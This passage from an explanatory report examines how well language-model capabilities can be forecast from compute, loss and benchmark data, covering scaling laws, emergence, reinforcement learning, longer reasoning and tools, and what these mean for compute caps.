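An error in the predicted loss therefore matters most near the middle of the curve. On a test with four options, b is 25% and a is 75%. If m is 10, an error of 0.02 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by almost 4 points near the middle and by only 0.3 points on the lower flat part, at a loss 0.4 above L₀. But if all the small models are on that flat part, their scores are nearly identical, and the forecaster can't tell where the climb will begin or how steep it will be.

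In December 2024, researchers tested the two-stage method with a "model ladder", a series of small models of increasing size. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the two models whose scores they wanted to predict. Those models had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 4 trillion and 5 trillion tokens. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions for both models were within 2 percentage points of their actual scores. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, often because the scores on those tasks were noisier.

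This is a good result for such a long extrapolation. Even the largest model on the ladder must have had at most a thirtieth of the compute of either target, a gap of about five doublings. But the method was designed for multiple-choice tasks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is not obvious which loss to use when the model has to write a program, since many programs could be correct.

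### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems marked by running the model's code. OpenAI registered the prediction before GPT-4 finished training and used only information from before the run. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models, trained with at most about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, had done on them. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate.

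OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate rather than the pass rate itself. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible while the pass rate is still low.

The forecast covered only problems that several smaller models could already solve often enough for OpenAI to estimate a pass rate on them, so it left out the problems on which a sudden jump was most likely. Berti and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't disclose its method and that it acknowledged some abilities remained unpredictable.

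One of OpenAI's own examples, a task called "hindsight neglect", shows how a trend can mislead. It comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the task in detail. The model must say whether a bet was worth taking, which depends on the bet's expected value, meaning the average gain if someone took it many times. The model first sees several solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. It then gets a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won.

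Extending the trend from earlier models can give the wrong forecast for the next one. One test asked models to judge bets, such as one with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20. Taking that bet is a mistake even if the person happens to win, because the expected value is a loss of $88. A model that has learned from the examples it was given to judge a bet by its result will approve of it. Larger models made this error more often until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone who had extended the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse. That error would have been harmless, but a developer could be equally wrong about a dangerous ability that seemed to be fading as its models grew.

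### Why scores stray from the curve

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation step by step. It converts the model's loss on the correct option into a probability, then divides that by the total probability of all the listed options to get the correct option's share. The model gets a mark if that share is larger than any other option's.

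They did this for five families of open models on a dozen benchmarks, and measured how closely each quantity tracked compute on every question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the loss on the correct option met the cutoff for close tracking, a correlation of 0.75 (1 would be perfect), for about 90% of the questions. The correct option's share met it for only about 40%, and the final mark for fewer still. Using the Brier score didn't restore the relationship, although Schaeffer's 2023 paper had used it to make jumps disappear.

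These invented figures for one question show what goes wrong:

| Model | Probability of correct option | Most likely wrong option | Other two options together | Correct option's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% | 1 |
| Medium | 6% | 7% | 3% | 38% | 0 |
| Large | 20% | 8% | 2% | 67% | 1 |

The probability of the correct answer at least triples each time, but the mark goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. A model that has learned to expect the name of a gas will give more probability to every gas on the list. Forecasting the mark therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of all the options will change. Schaeffer and colleagues found signs that the probabilities of wrong options also change predictably with compute, so such forecasts may be possible.

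Their result concerns single questions, but much of this noise cancels out in the average over a whole benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues found that total accuracy followed the loss, the Brier score and similar measures very closely. So a developer may know that its next model will score about 65% on a chemistry test instead of 60% without knowing which questions it will newly get right. That forecast is enough for comparing products, but not for a safety team worried about one particular step in making a weapon.

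Even total benchmark scores often change irregularly as models improve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found a close straight-line relationship between accuracy and a simple transformation of the loss for 18 of them (39%). On the rest, accuracy fell as the loss improved, went up and down, varied too much to show a clear line, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

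A pattern that holds in one laboratory may also disappear in another. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on the same tasks and found that scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in one group's models and erratically in the other's. The groups had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer options. Lourie and colleagues also found that, on a test of conversational questions, one set of training data looked better than another when loss was measured on web text but worse when it was measured on computer code.

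The 39% figure somewhat understates how predictable abilities are. A task counts as irregular if its accuracy follows a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, but forecasters can fit such curves too. Lourie and colleagues also allow that better measurement may remove some of the irregularities. Still, a developer can't assume that a dangerous ability will follow a regular curve just because other abilities do. It has to check how that ability has scaled in its own models, using its own test format.

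### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, argue that the second stage does more harm than good. They carried out 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and related accuracy directly to compute:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

C is the training compute, and each benchmark has its own constants A and α. Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

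As in the earlier calculation for exact-match scores, a compute step takes accuracy from s to s^r, but r is now k^(−α), which a developer can estimate from smaller models. If α were 0.3, for example, doubling compute could add at most about 8 points, and quadrupling it at most about 15. So for a benchmark that follows this law, and with methods unchanged, a compute cap limits the step in accuracy.

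The direct method's law was fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then used to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average error was about 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method, which predicts loss and then converts it into accuracy. The two-stage curves often fitted the smaller models better but extrapolated worse, because errors in the predicted loss grew in the conversion. In a separate breakdown by benchmark, the direct method's error ranged from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems.

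A factor of 6.7 is about 2.7 doublings, so it covers a fourfold compute step. But Krajewski and colleagues excluded any model that scored within 5 points of guessing, because those scores were too noisy to fit. Forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. Their method can therefore predict how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when it will appear. They also kept the model design and training text fixed. Models trained only on web text stayed close to chance in programming and mathematics, so a curve fitted to one mixture of text is little help in predicting results for another.

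Krajewski and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how well models can perform after post-training, given the compute used to pretrain them. They gathered results for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve showing the score that 98% of models at each level of compute should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, these limits are 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

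On four benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period's models still held for those of the next few months, with the share of newer models below it staying within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics, too many newer models scored above the curve for it to hold, and the best score developers could reach with the same pretraining compute kept rising.

A curve of the best results at each level of compute is close to what is needed to set a compute cap, since it describes what a model with that much compute could do if skilled people worked on it. It is weaker than an upper bound, though, because 2% of models score above it even if it is exactly right. Zhang and colleagues checked how many models exceed the curve, but not by how much. They also compared old and new models only within the range of compute that both groups covered, so they tested whether the curve holds over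 time, but not whether it extends to larger models. In mathematics, the curve went out of date within months.

### Detecting an ability before it appears

Forecasts based on accuracy fail at the start of the curve because a score of zero contains so little information. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) got around this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* by letting a model try each problem up to about 100,000 times, until it succeeded. If the first success comes on attempt K, the estimated success rate is 1/K. Unlike the partial-credit measures in the emergence debate, this estimates the score people care about, how often the model fully solves the problem.

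Their formula for the success rate is much like the one from Apple, with the number of parameters in place of compute:

success rate ≈ e^(−c / N^α)

Taking the logarithm twice turns this relationship into a straight line, which a forecaster can extend. The models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so doubling the parameters quadrupled the compute. Each row in the example below therefore uses four times the compute of the row before it. The starting rate is invented, and each doubling of the parameters reduces the exponent by 30%.

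| Training compute | Success rate | Average attempts until first success | Chance that 100 attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 3,100 | 3% |
| 16 | 0.4% | 280 | 30% |
| 64 | 1.9% | 52 | 86% |
| 256 | 6.3% | 16 | 99.9% |

A tester who allowed 100 attempts would probably see no successes from the first three models. If the tester instead sampled each model until it first succeeded, those models would provide three data points from which to extrapolate to the fourth and fifth.

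Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest one's score on HumanEval before they trained it. The prediction was off by 0.05%. On some other tasks, however, success rates increasingly outpaced the standard formula as models grew. They call this accelerated emergence and suspect that several internal circuits for the same task develop in parallel. A forecaster who extended a straight line through the smaller models' results would expect the ability to appear later than it does.

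Dense sampling doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time and hides any small improvement. It also requires a quick, automatic way to recognise success. Checking 100,000 short programs is easy, but it is impractical to run 100,000 attempts at a laboratory procedure or at a software job that takes an AI agent several hours.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took a different approach. A model that can't do a task when it sees only a few examples in its prompt may manage it after some extra training on that task, known as fine-tuning. They describe the start of an ability with a bent line:

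score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

Here L is the pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A sets how fast it rises. Fine-tuning raised E, so weaker models showed the ability, and more fine-tuning examples raised it further. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. To predict the loss at which models without fine-tuning would begin to succeed, they extended the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. They checked this prediction against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

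The method worked on all four benchmarks tested, but it didn't forecast far ahead. The table compares its reach with three possible steps. The last column uses the effective step of about 3.5 estimated earlier.

| Benchmark | How far ahead in compute the method worked | Enough for k = 2? | Enough for k = 4? | Enough for k = 2 plus six months of better methods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3-fold | yes | yes | yes |
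| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.9-fold | yes | just short | yes |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3-fold | yes | no | no |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9-fold | just short | no | no |

A cap of k = 2 is thus roughly within the range this method can predict, while a cap of k = 4 is at or beyond its limit. The match is looser than the table suggests, because Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. By the Chinchilla law, a fourfold increase in compute from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with 10²² FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.09. A prediction could therefore be off by a fourfold increase in compute and still count as correct, though many errors were much smaller.

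The method also produced a prediction for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which every version of Meta's Llama 2 scored close to zero. It predicted that models trained on the same text as Llama 2 would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion. The prediction remains untested because testing it would require a much larger model trained in the same way.

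Fine-tuning has a further drawback when the ability is dangerous, because the developer would need worked examples of the task and would end up with a model specialised in it. That may be acceptable for finding software flaws inside a secure laboratory, but much less so for designing pathogens. Berti and colleagues describe a milder alternative, in which researchers look for easier tasks whose scores correlate with the later ability. The researchers still have to know which ability they are trying to forecast.

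### Forecasts for AI agents

Newer benchmarks give a model a computer and a task to finish instead of a list of questions. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) gives forecasts for three of these. In SWE-bench Verified, the model must fix faults in real software, and in Cybench it attempts cybersecurity challenges. RE-Bench consists of machine learning research tasks, on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

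Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores from a model's release date, because most leading companies no longer disclosed how much compute they used. They use the date to predict the model's Elo rating, which comes from users who vote for the better of two models' answers, and then convert the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. In a test on 38 existing models, the typical error for the leading ones was about 10 points, compared with about 20 when they predicted the rating from compute instead. They suggest that the date works well because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. But forecasting from dates means assuming that compute will keep growing at its past rate, which is a problem for anyone planning under a compute cap.

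| Benchmark | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best set-up | Date for 90% (RE-Bench: expert level) | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The set-up, the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts, greatly affects its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. The dates in the table assume the best set-up, except for RE-Bench, where no such results were available.

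The SWE-bench forecast is now hard to judge. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Memorised answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so neither a score of 87% in January 2026 nor a lower one would prove whether the forecasters had correctly predicted the models' real abilities.

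The other two forecasts are too vague to be much use for planning one compute step at a time. The RE-Bench interval spans almost eight years, during which a developer under a cap might train dozens of models. The wide interval is justified, since Pimpale and colleagues had scores for only eight models on that benchmark. They also warned that nearly all their data came from before developers began training models to reason at length, so progress might be faster than they predicted.

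### The error on one compute step

A developer that keeps its methods fixed and raises compute no more than fourfold can expect to predict the next model's average benchmark score to within about 2 points, or 5 or 6 points on a difficult benchmark. This applies to benchmarks where current models already score clearly above guessing. The error figures come from small models, and changes in methods or post-training would increase the error.

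An error of that size can still matter for long jobs. If the next model is forecast to get 98% of single steps right, give or take 1.5 points, the longest job it has an even chance of finishing could be anywhere from 19 to 138 steps.

If every existing model fails at a known task, the main uncertainty is whether the next one will begin to succeed. Developers can use fine-tuning to predict this about one doubling ahead, and sometimes two. Dense sampling may let them predict further ahead if a computer can check the answers. A developer that uses neither method and predicts another score of zero could be wrong by as much as one step can add, which was up to 23 points for a doubling on the curve interpolated from GPT-3's arithmetic scores.

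Nobody can forecast a model's performance on a task that no one has thought to test, so the best available guide is how often performance on other tasks has jumped unexpectedly. Nearly a third of the BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues classified were emergent, but the models they compared were much further apart in compute than a cap would allow. A developer could measure the rate between its own successive models by writing new tasks after each model is finished and giving them to both that model and its predecessor. If none of 300 such tasks showed a large unexpected jump, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar tasks would. But people write tests for abilities they can imagine, and the abilities they fail to imagine may behave differently.

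## Gains from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining

Most of the forecasts described so far start from a model's pretraining compute or its loss. Since 2024, a large share of progress has come from work after pretraining, which barely changes either figure. Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, which is the model as it stands when pretraining ends, so later work cannot change it. That work can make the model far more capable through reinforcement learning (RL), longer reasoning when someone uses the model, and access to tools. A compute cap can count RL because it is training, but it misses longer reasoning and tools, except for any training that teaches a model to use them.

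### Equal loss, unequal ability

In December 2026, Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table gives his figures, as 机器之心 reports them, next to Epoch AI's public scores. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI | Epoch's confidence interval |
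|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 | 117.9–130.6 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 | 143.9–148.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 | 131.4–139.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 | – |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 | 129.0–139.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 | 138.1–143.5 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are ordinary chat models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with large amounts of RL to work through a problem in writing before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first reasoning model. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

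From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by only 0.002 while AECI rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on AECI. Kaplan concludes that a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

A compute cap would probably have led to the same mistake. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-4.5 used another tenfold increase in pretraining compute and that OpenAI then quietly retired it. A cap of k = 4 would have blocked a tenfold increase but allowed a reasoning model built on an existing base model, provided that the RL used no more than three times as much compute as the pretraining.

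Capability still rises with little change in loss, though on a smaller scale. Between June and August 2026, Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The loss fell from 0.250 to 0.248, and AECI rose from 169.9 to 174.6. An unreleased model from August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 (0.238 against 0.237) but scored 3.6 points lower on AECI, perhaps because Anthropic had done less work on it after pretraining. In a comment on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user inferred from Kaplan's chart that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from a single pretraining run. If so, pretraining compute did not change between those two releases.

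These gaps are much smaller than the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. Across Anthropic's 2026 models, lower loss generally went with a higher score. So loss is informative about ability, but a developer can raise or lower the score by several points without changing the loss.

### How far to trust the index

Both indices use item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness a, chosen so that the following formula fits the known scores as well as possible:

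expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, explains that evaluators can place a model on the ECI scale even if it has results from only some of the tests. They can also combine a company's internal benchmarks with public ones.

The size of a point is arbitrary, because Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 can correspond to very different gains on different benchmarks. If a were 0.1, they would raise a model's score from 50% to 82% on a benchmark of middling difficulty, but only from 2% to 9% on a very hard one. A rise from 170 to 180 also may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140.

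Outsiders can't inspect the internal tests that feed into AECI. 机器之心 also points out that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones, which may make Claude look better in comparisons between the companies.

Neither problem affects Kaplan's main point much, because it relies on comparisons within one company, and the public index puts OpenAI's models in the same order. Epoch's intervals for o1 and o3 lie entirely above those for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so that point would hold without Anthropic's data. The evidence from Claude is weaker, because the difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet is well within the uncertainty and the intervals for 3.6 and 3.7 overlap slightly.

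### How reinforcement learning adds ability

RL works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics question with a known numerical answer or a programming task with tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, perhaps 64, and a program marks each one right or wrong. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts and lowers it for those in the worse ones. Over many problems, the model picks up habits such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working, because attempts that include them succeed more often.

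The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the cleanest public demonstration in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It applied RL directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model's success rate on a single attempt at AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The pretraining loss stayed the same because DeepSeek didn't repeat the pretraining.

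By DeepSeek's figures, this RL run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for training V3. It added less than 4% to the total, so even a cap of k = 1.04 would have allowed it. The rise of more than 50 points somewhat overstates the practical improvement, because the chat version of V3 that DeepSeek had already released scored 39%. The finished R1 still scored about 40 points higher, at about 80%.

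RL can be this cheap because developers have often used little of it. A rough count of its operations is

C(RL) ≈ 8 × N × T

where N is the number of active parameters and T the total number of tokens in all the attempts. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. Ten million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, by a model with 100 billion active parameters, come to 8 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than 1% of a pretraining run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

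Suppose a developer's RL has so far used a fraction f of its pretraining compute, and that it keeps the pretraining the same size for its next model. A cap of k on the total then allows RL compute to grow by a factor of

k + (k − 1)/f

If f is 1% and k is 2, RL compute can grow 102-fold in a single step. How much this improves the model's abilities depends on how the gains from RL scale with compute.

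### Smooth curves and sudden starts

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They found that the success rate on problems held back from training follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for RL, R₀ is the success rate before RL starts, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Some training methods had higher ceilings than others, while many details affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling. With a stable method, Khatri and colleagues could predict the rest of a run from its early part, and they used this to forecast the results of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

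So gains from RL can be as regular as gains from pretraining. But even with a regular curve, the step from one model to the next can be large if the cap applies to total compute. The table shows what a cap of k = 2 allows if pretraining compute stays the same and B is 1, a value chosen for illustration.

| RL compute so far, as a share of pretraining | Growth in RL compute that k = 2 allows | Largest part of the whole RL gain that one step could bring |
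|---|---|---|
| 1% | 102-fold | 82% |
| 5% | 22-fold | 65% |
| 10% | 12-fold | 55% |
| 100% | 3-fold | 27% |

A developer that has barely started with RL could thus get most of its method's gains in one model without exceeding the cap. If B were higher, the steps would be larger. The gap narrows as RL takes up more of the budget, and some developers raised that share quickly. When OpenAI announced o3 in April 2025, it reported using about ten times as much RL training compute as for o1. If o1's RL had used 5% as much compute as its pretraining, total training compute would have grown by a factor of only 1.4, for a gain of 6.5 points on AECI. Three months later, xAI said Grok 4 used roughly as much compute for RL as for pretraining. From there, a cap of k = 2 would limit the next increase in RL compute to about threefold.

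Charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024 also suggest regularity. Accuracy on AIME rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of RL compute, and also with the logarithm of the compute the model uses to answer. The line for RL is about half as steep, so if a hundredfold increase in answering compute takes a model from 20% to 80%, the same improvement from RL would need about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

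One likely reason is that RL gives the model little information for the compute it uses. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is marked only once, as right or wrong, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token. This inefficiency mattered little while RL was a tiny share of total compute, but further gains would eventually need so much compute that a cap would limit them.

These curves all average over problems that the model can already sometimes solve. Harder problems may provide no training signal for RL, because if all 64 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same score and the algorithm has no basis for reinforcing one over another. In the earlier invented example for dense sampling, a fourfold increase in compute raised the success rate from 0.03% to 0.4%. With 64 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one success would rise from 2% to 23%. RL might therefore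 achieve almost nothing on the old model and a great deal on the new one, even though the two base models look nearly equally bad at the task.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models on families of artificial programming problems, including some that the models could not solve at first. In some cases the reward stayed near zero for a long time, and then accuracy climbed abruptly to almost 100%. A developer who watched only the success rate would have had little warning of the jump. To get learning started on the hardest families, the researchers used aids such as a warm-up phase that gave credit for partly correct programs.

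Researchers still disagree about how often RL creates an ability rather than making an existing one reliable. Pachocki leans towards the latter, writing that the methods applied after pretraining are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that pretraining produced. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) supports this view. The RL-trained models it tested beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models solved as many problems or more when each had many attempts.

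To forecast gains from RL, a developer could apply dense sampling to the base model and list the problems it occasionally solves, which RL might teach it to solve routinely. However, the list would miss some of the sudden successes that Sun and colleagues found, and both experiments used far less RL than a frontier model receives. The list is probably a useful early warning for problems with checkable answers, but it can't be treated as an upper limit on what a model could solve after RL.

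A compute cap would have to count the operations used to generate attempts, run any model that grades them, and learn from them. It would also have to cover models that learn from another model's output. DeepSeek trained six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1, and these models became much better at mathematics without any RL of their own.

### Longer reasoning and tools

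Even after training ends, a reasoning model's score depends on how much it writes before it answers. On competition mathematics, it is fairly typical for a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer to raise the score from about 20% to 80%, or roughly 9 percentage points per doubling. This doesn't count as training compute, and users can often choose how much to use after the model's release. A developer that tests a model with little reasoning before each answer may therefore release a model considerably more capable than its tests showed.

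Answer length also complicates the comparison between Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the newer model's score rises steadily with the length of its answers, and a large part of its advantage comes from writing longer ones. RL taught it to use the extra length well, but longer answers cost more each time the model runs, which limits who can use the full ability and how often. This limit may be temporary, because developers can train the next model on the best of the long answers to reach the same results with shorter ones.

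In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) was early to identify the difficulty for regulators. Governments in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were preparing or revising rules on frontier AI, largely on the assumption that more advanced abilities would come from bigger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. A cap on each model's total training compute has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it can at least include RL.

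Tools have even less to do with anything a compute cap counts. A tool is a program that the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. Separate software runs the program and adds the result to the text the model is reading. A calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes, a search engine supplies facts the model never learned, and a system for running code lets the model test its work before answering. In Meta's *Toolformer* (2023), a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned when to call a calculator beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on mathematical word problems.

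Such a project involves little training, and often none. The better set-up that nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench did not change the model, so the compute step was 1. Outsiders build many such set-ups, so the developer may not know about an improvement until after it has released the model.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure all such gains on one scale. They surveyed tools, prompting methods, software that organises a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. For each, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would improve benchmark scores by the same amount. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning, where needed, typically cost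 less than 1% as much as the original training.

By that estimate, a single enhancement that takes little compute could be worth more than the whole step that a cap of k = 4 allows. But the survey drew on published results rather than new experiments, and each figure applies only to the tasks the enhancement was meant for. For example, a calculator worth a twentyfold increase on arithmetic wouldn't help with translation. Multiplying the gains together could also overstate their combined effect, because two methods may correct the same mistakes.

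The survey predates reasoning models. In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg compared the improvement from reasoning training on some benchmarks to the improvement from the move to the Transformer. Epoch's public scores allow another rough estimate. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4 and scored 11.4 points higher. If each tenfold increase adds 11.4 points, the 14-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 corresponds to a 17-fold increase in pretraining compute, and the 18-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 corresponds to about a 42-fold increase.

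Those numbers should be treated with caution. GPT-4.5 benefited from two years of better methods as well as more compute, so compute alone added fewer points and the true equivalents may be higher. Epoch's score for GPT-4 is also very uncertain, and across its confidence interval the figure for o1 ranges from about 4 to more than 1,000. Even the lowest value would use up an entire fourfold step.

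### The acceleration since 2024

If RL added a new source of progress, models should have started to improve faster when developers adopted it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, grew 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch notes that this acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. In a related analysis, Epoch estimated progress since the first reasoning models at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

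The timing only roughly fits this explanation. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the break in Epoch's trend, and several models without long reasoning already lie on the faster line. The earlier slope is also less reliable because the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a further study, Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures of ability, but these concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. RL should help most in those areas, so the pattern supports the explanation, but abilities in other areas may not have sped up. Epoch's index and METR's time horizon are also not fully independent, since developers may train for the kinds of task that both measure.

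In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made the case for RL more specific. Splitting Epoch's data by company shows that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed none at the time, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people attributed this later change to AI agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests that it may simply have been large-scale RL reaching Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so the frontier did not speed up twice to reach four times its original rate.

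This explanation is simple, and it would matter for a compute cap, because a one-time change of method at each company would have raised the rate of progress without any change in the growth of pretraining compute. But it doesn't fit Anthropic's record perfectly. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best score jumped by 7.5 points with its first reasoning model in February 2025, rose by only 2.2 points up to August, and then rose by another 6.1 by late November. Anthropic was clearly using RL before the late acceleration, although perhaps not at large scale. Its pretraining loss also fell more quickly in 2026, so better base models probably account for some of the progress since then.

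dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, offers another reading of Anthropic's scores, after redrawing a METR chart of AECI in several ways. A large jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one, fits about as well as METR's trend lines. On this reading, part of the acceleration came from one unusually strong model, and part from using it inside the company. METR could publish very little of the underlying data, so outsiders can't settle the question.

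In 2026 the pattern at OpenAI was the reverse of that in 2024. Its pretraining loss began to fall several times faster, but neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break then. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December 2026. They think models differ both in the quality of the base model and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, and both indices allow models as many output tokens as are useful. OpenAI's progress has come from both sources, in proportions that have changed over time.

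On this account, scores rose in 2024 and 2025 mostly because models learned to reason at length. In 2026 gains from longer reasoning slowed, but better base models contributed more, so scores kept rising at about the same rate. METR offers this as a hypothesis in a note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis could be tested, because it implies that scores should follow the loss curve much more closely when models must answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledges that OpenAI's models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, which fits this prediction.

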